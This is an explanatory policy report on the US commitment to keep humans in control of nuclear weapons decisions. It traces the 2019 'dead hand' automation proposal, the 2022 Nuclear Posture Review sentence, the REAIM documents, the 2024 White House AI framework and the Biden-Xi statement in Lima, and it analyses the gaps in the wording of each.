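# The US pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use: what has happened to it since 2025

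## How a US decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where the human stands

Only the president of the United States can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. The promise is one sentence in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a formal public statement of nuclear policy. Armed forces are now using artificial intelligence (AI) in more of their work, so it matters a good deal what that sentence covers. That depends on who detects an attack, who tells the president, who carries out the order and how long each of them has.

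The process depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, aircraft, command posts and procedures that warn of an attack, link the president to advisers and carry orders to the forces. NC3 includes 250 separate systems by some estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, operates NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a conflict between the requirement that a president's order always get through and the requirement that no weapon ever go off without one.

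### The president's sole authority

Presidential control goes back to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). This authority rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command".

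Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to ask about a strike, he would first want to find out from his own operations center what was happening. An incoming attack would leave very little time for such discussions.

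### What happens when missiles are in the air

Planners write the nuclear strike options long before any crisis. Each new president keeps the existing guidance on what strikes should achieve or issues new guidance. The Pentagon and STRATCOM turn this guidance into targets and plans, and a short menu of those plans travels with the president in a briefcase called the "football".

Everything after that may have to fit into half an hour, because a long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it lifts off. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

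People then have to decide whether the signal is real. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, describes the procedure. (The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.) Automated displays show the event, officers confirm it by voice with the crews at the sensor sites, and intelligence may corroborate it. For North America, the commander of NORAD then judges whether the warning is valid and how likely it is that an attack is under way.

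That judgment is meant to rest on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. Sun glare that causes a false reading on an infrared sensor should not cause one on radar. But radar can't detect the missile until it comes within range, roughly 10 minutes after launch by Knight-Boyle's figures, depending on where it was launched. A president under pressure could give the order before the data from the second sensor arrived.

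Using two sensors does not remove the risk of error either. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction on detecting missile launches and nuclear detonations (NUDETs), which STRATCOM may have since replaced. The instruction divides warning into three jobs: detecting an event against background noise such as the aurora, working out whether the event threatens anyone, and notifying the command centers. Its drafters accepted that they could adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them.

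Duty officers alert their superiors through an emergency conference call. If the situation develops slowly, they add more senior people one by one; in a sudden mass attack, they would probably bring in the president at once. When the discussion turns to nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference, and the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on them. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, wrote that this briefing can be as short as 30 seconds. He also reported that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often did not get word in time, and that sometimes only the president and the STRATCOM commander were on the call.

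Outside analysts have estimated how long the president then has to decide, but they start and stop the clock at different points. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than 10 minutes. Blair's figure for some high-threat situations was six minutes or less. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time it takes to confirm the attack and launch the land-based missiles. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, estimate that launching takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for sensing, conferring and deciding combined.

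The president can pick a plan from the menu, ask STRATCOM for a new one if there is time, or wait. To order a strike, he identifies himself with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code only proves who is speaking and does not unlock anything. The Pentagon command center then writes a message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that release the weapons. Knight-Boyle puts this step at one minute, and Blair at a couple of minutes. The message goes straight to the launch crews. Senior commanders receive it at the same moment, but Blair argued that they could almost certainly not stop it.

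The crews check the message against codes in their safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and they launch by turning keys together. Two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three refuse, about two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, four people reportedly take part, and the missiles are ready to launch in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

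| Step | Who or what acts | Time available or needed | Part of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites, then radars | Almost at once by satellite; about 10 minutes after launch by radar | Informing |
| Assessment | Warning crews, the NORAD and STRATCOM commanders | A few minutes, partly while waiting for radar | Informing |
| Conference and briefing | Advisers, the STRATCOM commander | As little as 30 seconds for the briefing on options | Informing |
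| Decision | The president | Between two and ten minutes, depending on the estimate | The decision itself |
| Authentication and sending | The Pentagon command center | One or two minutes | Executing |
| Launch | Missile and submarine crews | About two minutes on land, 12 to 15 at sea | Executing |

The last column is an interpretation, because the Review does not list the actions its sentence covers. The handbook's division of NC3 into five functions offers some guidance. Situation monitoring, planning and "decision-making" (the assessment and consultation around a possible order) belong with informing. Force direction, which covers carrying out and terminating a strike, belongs with executing. Force management, which covers the training, deployment and upkeep of the forces, fits neither well. The word "critical" is more open to dispute. A program that revises target lists months before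 a crisis affects what the president will see during it, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether the program's work is critical to informing the decision.

The timings in the table describe the hardest case, a decision to launch while an attack is under way. The United States keeps the ability to do this, but the Department of Defense said in 2022 that the country does not rely on it, that US forces can absorb a first strike, and that the most plausible scenarios leave time for full deliberation. Blair thought practice had never matched that position. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who described a system built to push the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived, and Blair added that exercises still rehearsed launching that early. If the United States were considering using nuclear weapons first, the president might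 not face this time limit.

### In, on and out of the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person decides that it should. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and the person can only step in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without a person deciding or stepping in. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition of "human in the loop" from 2012 Pentagon wording about weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets.

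Those terms come from a debate about drones and other weapons that can find their own targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. It also describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, though its users have a person make the final decision. The human's role can therefore depend as much on standing orders, which can change quickly, as on engineering.

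The United States does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. The Pentagon's general directive on autonomy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the common belief that it requires a human in the loop a myth. In 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the department to review the directive. The nuclear pledge is separate from that directive and stricter. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions among nuclear-armed states, and Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds those states to keeping humans in control.

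The definition fits the execution of a decision well enough. A land-based missile stays in its silo until officers turn their keys, so they are plainly in the loop. It is less clear how the definition applies to informing the decision, because a warning system does not engage a target. One sensible reading is that a person should vouch for every warning before it reaches the president. Yet the 2011 instruction allowed "the sensor system and or operator" to notify command centers, which leaves open whether a person always vouched for a warning before that early notification. Regional missile warnings went through a separate system that shares some equipment with the strategic one. Its operators had to take two separate actions to release a message in peacetime, but the site commander could cut that to one in a crisis.

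### Old automation and new

Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s, when a network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment connected air-defense centers watching for Soviet bombers. Most automation of this kind follows rules that people wrote. The 2011 instruction describes one such rule. Warning messages travel over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the software deletes whichever copy arrives second. An engineer can read a rule like that and work out what the program will do with any message.

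Machine learning does not rely on written rules. Developers give a program many examples, such as rocket launches and things that look like them, and adjust it until it sorts them correctly. They can measure its accuracy on test cases, but they usually cannot trace step by step how it reaches a result. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a machine-learning system trained mainly on text. It can summarize intelligence reports or draft options for a commander, but what it writes can be fluent and still wrong. Software of any of these types counts as decision support when it sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for a person who then decides.

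The 2022 promise does not distinguish between these systems. A person can be in the loop with any of them, but the person's task changes. An officer looking at a rule-based alert mostly has to ask whether the sensor was working and whether the rule suits the case. With a learned system, the officer also has to ask what the system learned.

### How to tell whether the pledge continues

The Congressional Research Service describes nuclear posture reviews as periodic assessments by the executive branch. The pledge of human control in the 2022 review is therefore policy rather than law, and a later president can replace it or stop mentioning it. President Trump's second administration inherited the pledge in January 2025.

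1. Is the old text still in force? Silence from a new administration does not withdraw a published policy, but it does not show that anyone still follows it either.
2. Has the government repeated it? A fresh statement shows that the officials now in charge know of the commitment and are willing to own it in public.
3. Did they use the same words? A promise of human control over "the decision" alone could leave out the sensors and software that tell the president what is happening. Dropping "informing" and keeping "executing" would have much the same effect.
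4. Did the statement come from someone with authority to bind the government? Congress can do it by statute. Within the executive branch, the Department of Defense names presidential directives as the authoritative source of requirements for NC3. A STRATCOM commander can describe how the command works and what it intends, but has to meet requirements that come from above.

The president's guidance on using nuclear weapons is secret. The law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of any new version, but a directive on human control could still exist or lapse without the public knowing.

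## How the pledge came to be written, 2019 to October 2022

American officials long assumed that people would decide on a nuclear strike and carry it out, and few saw any need to promise this. In August 2019, two writers on deterrence argued that the United States might have to automate part of the process.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) started from the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to cut it again. They quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Most other cruise missiles are much slower, but they can fly low along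 roundabout routes that radar misses, and an enemy could aim the first of them at the command system. A president might then have no time to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order.

Lowther and McGiffin considered several options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also station fast missiles near its adversaries to try to frighten them into negotiating. All of these had drawbacks, so they proposed a command system based on AI. The president would approve a set of responses in advance. In an attack, the software would detect the incoming weapons, choose the approved response that fit, and direct the forces to carry it out.

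They were less confident in the technology than their title suggests. They noted that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but can't practice nuclear war that way. They also wrote that, whichever remedy the country chose, their main concern was the loss of decision time.

"Dead hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By Lowther and McGiffin's account, Soviet leaders would have activated it only if they feared losing control of their forces, and it would then have launched the remaining arsenal quickly and automatically. They cited a former commander of Russia's missile forces who described it as improved and still working. The system they proposed for the United States would go further, as they acknowledged, because its software would assess the threat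 and decide the response itself. It would also have acted when the president was alive but had too little time to decide.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, doubts that the United States would gain much from either. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Nukes and AI*, he said that Russia automated because its leaders did not trust their own people to launch. American crews train extensively to follow a president's order, and planners have prepared for the loss of the country's leaders. He argued that removing people from the process would add a great deal of risk to save a president a few very stressful minutes.

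The Pentagon's most senior AI official rejected the idea within weeks. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference in September 2019 that he had read the article and his immediate answer was "No. We do not." Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) also quotes him as saying that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the military, but nuclear command and control gave him pause. His center had no part in modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued against an American dead hand on the website that had published the original proposal.

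Shanahan's reluctance went beyond automated launch, so it was broader than the 2022 pledge, which allows AI in the nuclear command system. Breaking Defense also reported that by 2019 the Pentagon's usual phrase for human involvement with AI and weapons had become "human on the loop", partly because some operations, such as those in cyberspace, move too fast to wait for a person's permission. The nuclear pledge went back to the stricter "in the loop".

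### From a commission's advice to a joint statement

The proposal for a written pledge came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress set up under a 2019 defense law. The Cipher Brief noted in a column that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and that a former deputy secretary of defense was vice chairman. The commission released a draft of its final report in early January 2021 and discussed it at an online meeting on January 25, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

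In its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked the government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and it wanted Washington to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment.

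The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but still thought them useful. They reasoned that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all are safer if none builds a command system that might start a war by accident, but each has a reason to build one if it suspects that the others are doing so. A public promise could reduce that suspicion. In a footnote, they admitted that this would do little about a government that trusted machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order, which is McGuire's explanation for Perimeter. In another footnote, they accepted AI in early warning, including software that combines data from several sensors to check a detection by one of them.

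McGuire had worked with the commission and took the idea to the White House. He recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the government renounce AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials replied that this was weird, because they saw no reason anyone would use AI that way. By his account, the sentence "slipped into the review" more or less because those officials had more important concerns. This is the memory of one participant who favored the idea, but it fits the lack of any public fight over the wording.

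The government sent Congress a classified version of the Review in March 2022 but did not publish an unclassified one until October 27. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration’s Nuclear Posture Review* gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the likely cause of the delay. Two public statements appeared between the two versions.

Britain made its pledge first, in its defense AI strategy of June 15, 2022. The Ministry of Defence promised that, whatever use Britain made of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and it urged other nuclear states to promise something similar. The ministry thought AI might speed up escalation, but that better modeling might also make a miscalculation less likely. A minister, Lord Coaker, has since repeated the promise almost word for word, according to the UK Defence Journal's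 *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*.

Within weeks, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated July 29 for the August review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons, and described this as consistent with long-standing policy. They also condemned Russia's war and its nuclear threats. Russia and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, did not join the paper.

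Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the American sentence was a first among those five states and that Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022. But the British and joint statements were made public before the Review. Vaddi could still be right if the classified March version already contained the sentence, which is plausible because the joint paper and the Review match closely.

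### What the 2022 sentence covers

The United States pledged to "maintain a human 'in the loop'" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President to initiate and ...".

| Statement | What it asks of people | What it covers | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 (advice) | To make the decision | Authorizing nuclear use | Yes |
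| Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | To keep "political control" | British nuclear weapons, at all times | Yes |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, August 2022 | To keep "control and involvement" | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Department of Defense, October 2022 | To be "in the loop" | Critical actions in informing and executing the president's decisions to start and stop nuclear use | No |

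The Review's drafters wanted language about AI, according to Vaddi, but the pledge does not mention it. The Review places the pledge at the end of a paragraph about the accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, after assurances about safeguards and reliable sensors. Because the pledge does not specify AI, it also covers older kinds of automation.

The pledge applies "in all cases," with no exception for a launch during an attack. It therefore covers the situation that worried Lowther and McGiffin, in which there is little time to decide.

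The pledge covers "all actions critical to" a president's decisions on nuclear use, but the Review does not say who decides what is critical. This matters because the official description of nuclear command is very broad. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written after he had left the military, quotes the definition of one of its functions, "situation monitoring", which includes information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and "worldwide events of interest". Almost any intelligence report could fit that definition, so the pledge's scope depends almost entirely on what counts as "critical". Shanahan adds that software outside the nuclear system, such as a language model that helps an analyst with an unrelated assessment, can influence what a president hears without anyone in the room knowing. Officials cannot put a person in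 charge of such a step if nobody has recognized it as critical.

Participants at a 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI might be used in the nuclear command system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). They also found no common understanding of what different governments' promises meant in practice. The Trump administration's 2026 restatement of the pledge, which the Arms Control Association compares with the original, omits the phrase "all actions critical to".

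The words "informing and executing" extended the pledge well beyond the commission's advice, which concerned only the decision itself. The pledge did not ban AI from either task. McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as "no AI in NC3", and he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning. The text leaves open whether an officer must vouch for every warning or need only supervise the software that produces it.

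"Executing" raises a different problem. Vaddi imagined a president approving a plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and striking their targets. He asked whether a person would have to approve each strike. He said that no American nuclear delivery system works this way today, but he thought people might see advantages in one 30 years from now. The Review mentions execution separately from the decision, so the president's approval alone would not seem to satisfy it. The Review does not specify how many people would have to act, or at which step.

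The Lowther and McGiffin proposal shows how much difference the words "informing" and "executing" make. Under a rule that only humans may authorize nuclear use, a supporter of their system could argue that the president had authorized the response by approving it in advance. That argument fails under the 2022 text, because software that detected an attack and directed the forces by itself would be informing and executing the decision with no human in the loop.

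The pledge covers **"decisions by the President to initiate and terminate"** the use of nuclear weapons, so it protects decisions to stop a nuclear war as well as to start one. Missiles cannot be recalled in flight, so an order to terminate could only hold back weapons not yet launched. Such an order still matters because the Review's stated aim if deterrence fails is to end the conflict with as little damage as possible. A system that halted strikes automatically would also break the pledge, and an enemy who learned how to trigger it could prevent the United States from using its weapons.

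The period in between is less clear. McGuire supposed that once nuclear weapons had been launched, AI would probably be making many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. That is hard to reconcile with "in all cases" if each new strike counts as a fresh decision to initiate, which the text does not settle. The text also refers only to the president's decisions. If a president delegated some of them to a commander in the field, a possibility Vaddi mentioned, the literal wording would not cover them, though the joint paper's phrase "sovereign decisions" might.

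### The 2018 Review and the weight of the 2022 one

The three governments could fairly call human control a long-standing practice, but the written promise was new or nearly new. The previous Nuclear Posture Review, which the first Trump administration issued in February 2018, appears to have contained nothing comparable. To show that its principle was already American policy, the commission cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook that requires the president's explicit authorization for nuclear use. It cited nothing from the 2018 Review, and it asked for the next one to include the affirmation. Vaddi also described the 2022 document as probably the first official strategy to treat AI and nuclear policy in any detail.

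The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) presents a more flexible command system as a means of deterring several adversaries in different ways. The Department of Defense's short summary, *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), calls for modernization to keep ahead of threats in space and cyberspace. These are reasons to replace old equipment, but they do not settle how much of the work people should do.

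A posture review is policy, not law, so a later president can depart from it without asking Congress or formally repealing anything. In 2018 the government listed the capacity to "hedge against an uncertain future" among the purposes of nuclear weapons, and The Washington Times (2022) found the same phrase in three earlier reviews. The Biden administration removed this purpose in the 2022 Review with a single line in a list of decisions. A later administration could drop the pledge of human control just as easily.

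The public text also does not, by itself, instruct anyone at a warning center or in a missile silo. The Department of Defense said in 2022 that it would update its guidance on nuclear use after publishing the Review. If the pledge changed what officers and engineers had to do, it did so through classified guidance of this kind and the technical requirements for new equipment.

A policy can last a long time without a statute. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons also rests largely on policy tradition, as Knight-Boyle observes, but successive governments have reaffirmed it in numerous documents. By the end of October 2022, the United States had put its promise of human control in only one Review and one joint paper.

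## From a US policy to a statement with China, 2023 to November 2024

Over the next two years, the Biden administration asked other governments to make the same promise and ordered its own agencies to keep it. The wording changed each time. China, which had not joined the 2022 joint paper, eventually accepted a much shorter version than the American one.

### The Political Declaration and its missing clause

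On February 16, 2023, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The declaration consisted of twelve non-binding guidelines. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists them all. Under the second, states should keep people involved and in control for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The clause took its wording from the 2022 joint paper with Britain and France, but the State Department was now recommending it to every country.

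By October 2023, the State Department had not announced any endorsements of the declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law. But 57 governments, including China's, had agreed to a vaguer "call to action" on military AI at the same summit in The Hague.

American diplomats then renegotiated the text. Vice President Kamala Harris announced in November that about 30 countries had endorsed a revised version, and more than 50 had done so by the following March. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the full revised text in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The text has an introduction, ten measures labeled A to J and a closing list of commitments. The nuclear clause is not in any of them.

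Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the declaration. He and Jenks comment on every paragraph of the new text but do not discuss the deletion. Depp (2024), writing from outside the government in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explained that many signatories were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He did not name those governments, but the explanation is plausible because almost all the endorsing countries have no nuclear weapons, and a guideline on how to decide to use them can look like accepting that they may be used. If Depp is right, the objection had nothing to do with human control.

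Depp expected the deletion to have little effect on US policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still contained the pledge. It probably had little effect on the other signatories either, because the only nuclear-armed states among them, Britain and France, had already made the same pledge. But it did remove the chance that other nuclear powers would later make the pledge by joining the declaration.

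The new text also addressed automation bias, which is relevant to nuclear warning and which the February version had not mentioned. Steene and Jenks describe this bias as a tendency to trust a machine too much and follow its recommendations without thinking. Under measure G, states should train people to resist it. Steene and Jenks also explain that "military AI capabilities" include software that helps leaders at all levels make decisions, as well as weapons. The measures on training, testing and shutting down faulty systems would therefore apply to software in a nuclear command system. But the declaration no longer called for a person at any particular step in that system.

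Two analysts wanted the United States to pursue the nuclear clause elsewhere. Depp suggested raising it at the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though he expected resistance from Russia. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, proposed a separate commitment by the nuclear powers. She thought it "could be an easy win" because the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle in practice.

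China did not endorse the declaration. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

### The Seoul blueprint

The nuclear clause returned in September 2024, at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. The fifth of the twenty points in the outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM (2024)), deals with weapons of mass destruction. It describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

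The February 2023 guideline did not include that last phrase. Adding it addressed the objection Depp had reported, because a government could now support human control over nuclear weapons without seeming to accept that anyone should have them. The drafters may well have added it for that reason.

Sixty-one states supported the blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). They included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, as Carnegie Council (2024) reported. Four nuclear-armed states had now backed the full wording on informing and executing.

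The Seoul text is weaker than the 2022 joint paper, in which three governments wrote that they "will maintain" human control. It only invites states, companies and other groups to stress that such control is crucial. It is not legally binding, and AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that it sets no penalty for violations. The article also shortened the clause to "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", which left out the limit to critical actions and made the commitment look broader than it was.

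China sent a delegation to Seoul but was among about 30 governments there that did not endorse the blueprint, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The organizers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

China's decision alone does not prove that it refused to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, although AFP's headline presents it that way. The nuclear clause is part of one point out of twenty, and China could have objected to any of the others, including one that cites the American declaration China had already declined to join. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's principles on governing AI, but she did not say why it had withheld support, Fox News (2024) reported.

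There is better evidence that China was reluctant about the nuclear commitment itself. That summer Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at Biden's National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision and that all countries should commit to this. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had disclosed that China refused to do so. Experts told GZERO that China had signaled support at the United Nations for human control of powerful weapons, but had avoided a direct official statement about nuclear decisions.

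### An order to the government's own agencies

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the National Security Council released rules to go with it. Those rules, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibit nine uses of AI. Most of the prohibitions protect civil liberties, for instance by barring agencies from tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The ninth bars agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

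The framework therefore bans removing the human from the work covered by either half of the 2022 pledge. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* summarized it as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. This omits the "informing" half, which covers the people who check warnings and advise the president.

A public pledge is a statement to citizens and foreign governments of what the United States intends to do, and the penalty for breaking it is mainly political. Officials must obey an internal prohibition even if nobody outside the government would ever learn of a violation. A Pentagon office that bought software to replace the officers who check missile warnings, for example, would be disobeying the White House. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from its prohibitions (Liang,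 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).

Outsiders could not enforce the rule in court, because a footnote specifies that the framework creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. The deputies committee of the National Security Council could change the rule at a meeting, without going to Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, complained that the policy as a whole lacked transparency and independent oversight and largely let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks.

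The prohibition is also narrower than the pledge. The 2022 sentence applies to automation of any kind, but the framework applies only to AI. The words "intent or purpose" create another gap. If an agency kept its officers in place but they came, over the years, to approve whatever the software recommended, they would no longer be exercising real judgment, yet the agency could say it had never meant to remove them. The word "remove" raises a similar difficulty because it suggests that a person is already doing the job. New software that performed an analysis no officer had ever done would not clearly replace anyone.

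In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) writes that "human in the loop" generally means some direct human involvement in a process. The phrase doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so an official applying the ban would have to decide.

The framework's other rules fill part of this gap. They require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes any system whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Nuclear warning is not among the listed examples, but software that judged whether an attack was real would very probably meet the definition. An agency would then have to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias. The agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these requirements for up to a year at a time, according to the text of the White House framework.

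Another of the nine prohibitions bars agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless they warn the reader. A president could therefore receive an analysis that no person had written, provided that it carried a label and was not "critical" to informing a nuclear decision. As with the 2022 pledge, much depends on who decides what is critical.

The framework also requires military uses of AI to follow the Political Declaration, making the declaration's voluntary measures mandatory for the US armed forces. Its separate prohibition restored the nuclear rule that had been dropped from the declaration. It was uncertain how long either provision would last, because the Republican Party had campaigned on revoking Biden's earlier executive order on AI.

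### How Biden and Xi came to make a statement

Biden and Xi agreed to work together on AI risk at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, but that summer the White House still described China as unwilling to commit to human control of nuclear weapons use. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. On November 16, Xi accepted a sentence on human control when he met Biden in Lima, Peru.

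According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". They also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) quote both statements in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*.

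China published its own accounts the next day. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a formal one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and a ministry spokesperson issued a fuller one a few hours later. An official Chinese summary made the same point about human control as the American account, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). Each government writes its own readout, so a sentence that appeared only in the American one would have been weak evidence of what Xi had accepted.

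Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the purpose to reporters that day (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a straightforward principle was a good place to begin reducing nuclear risk. He did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

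A reporter asked whether and how China had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making. When another question assumed that the two sides had negotiated the statement in advance, he did not dispute this. He said only that they did not have this agreement at Woodside but had it now, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

The wording may explain part of the change. Xi had to accept only one sentence in Lima, about the decision itself, whereas the Seoul blueprint was a long document that covered many other subjects and extended human control to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The Lima statement also came from two leaders meeting as equals, while the blueprint came from a summit that American allies had organized. Neither government has confirmed that these differences were decisive.

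### What the Lima sentence covers

| Text | What it covers | Form | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Non-binding guideline | The United States alone |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Military AI in general, with no nuclear clause | Non-binding measures | More than 50 countries by March 2024 |
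| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Non-binding statement of principle | 61 states, without China |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Critical actions in informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Order to US agencies | The US government |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation by two leaders | The United States and China |

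The Lima sentence is much narrower than the 2022 Review and does not mention the work of informing a leader. Software could detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response without any officer checking the result. If the leader then made the choice, a government could plausibly say that it had kept human control over the decision, even if the leader had only a few minutes and no independent way to tell whether the software was right.

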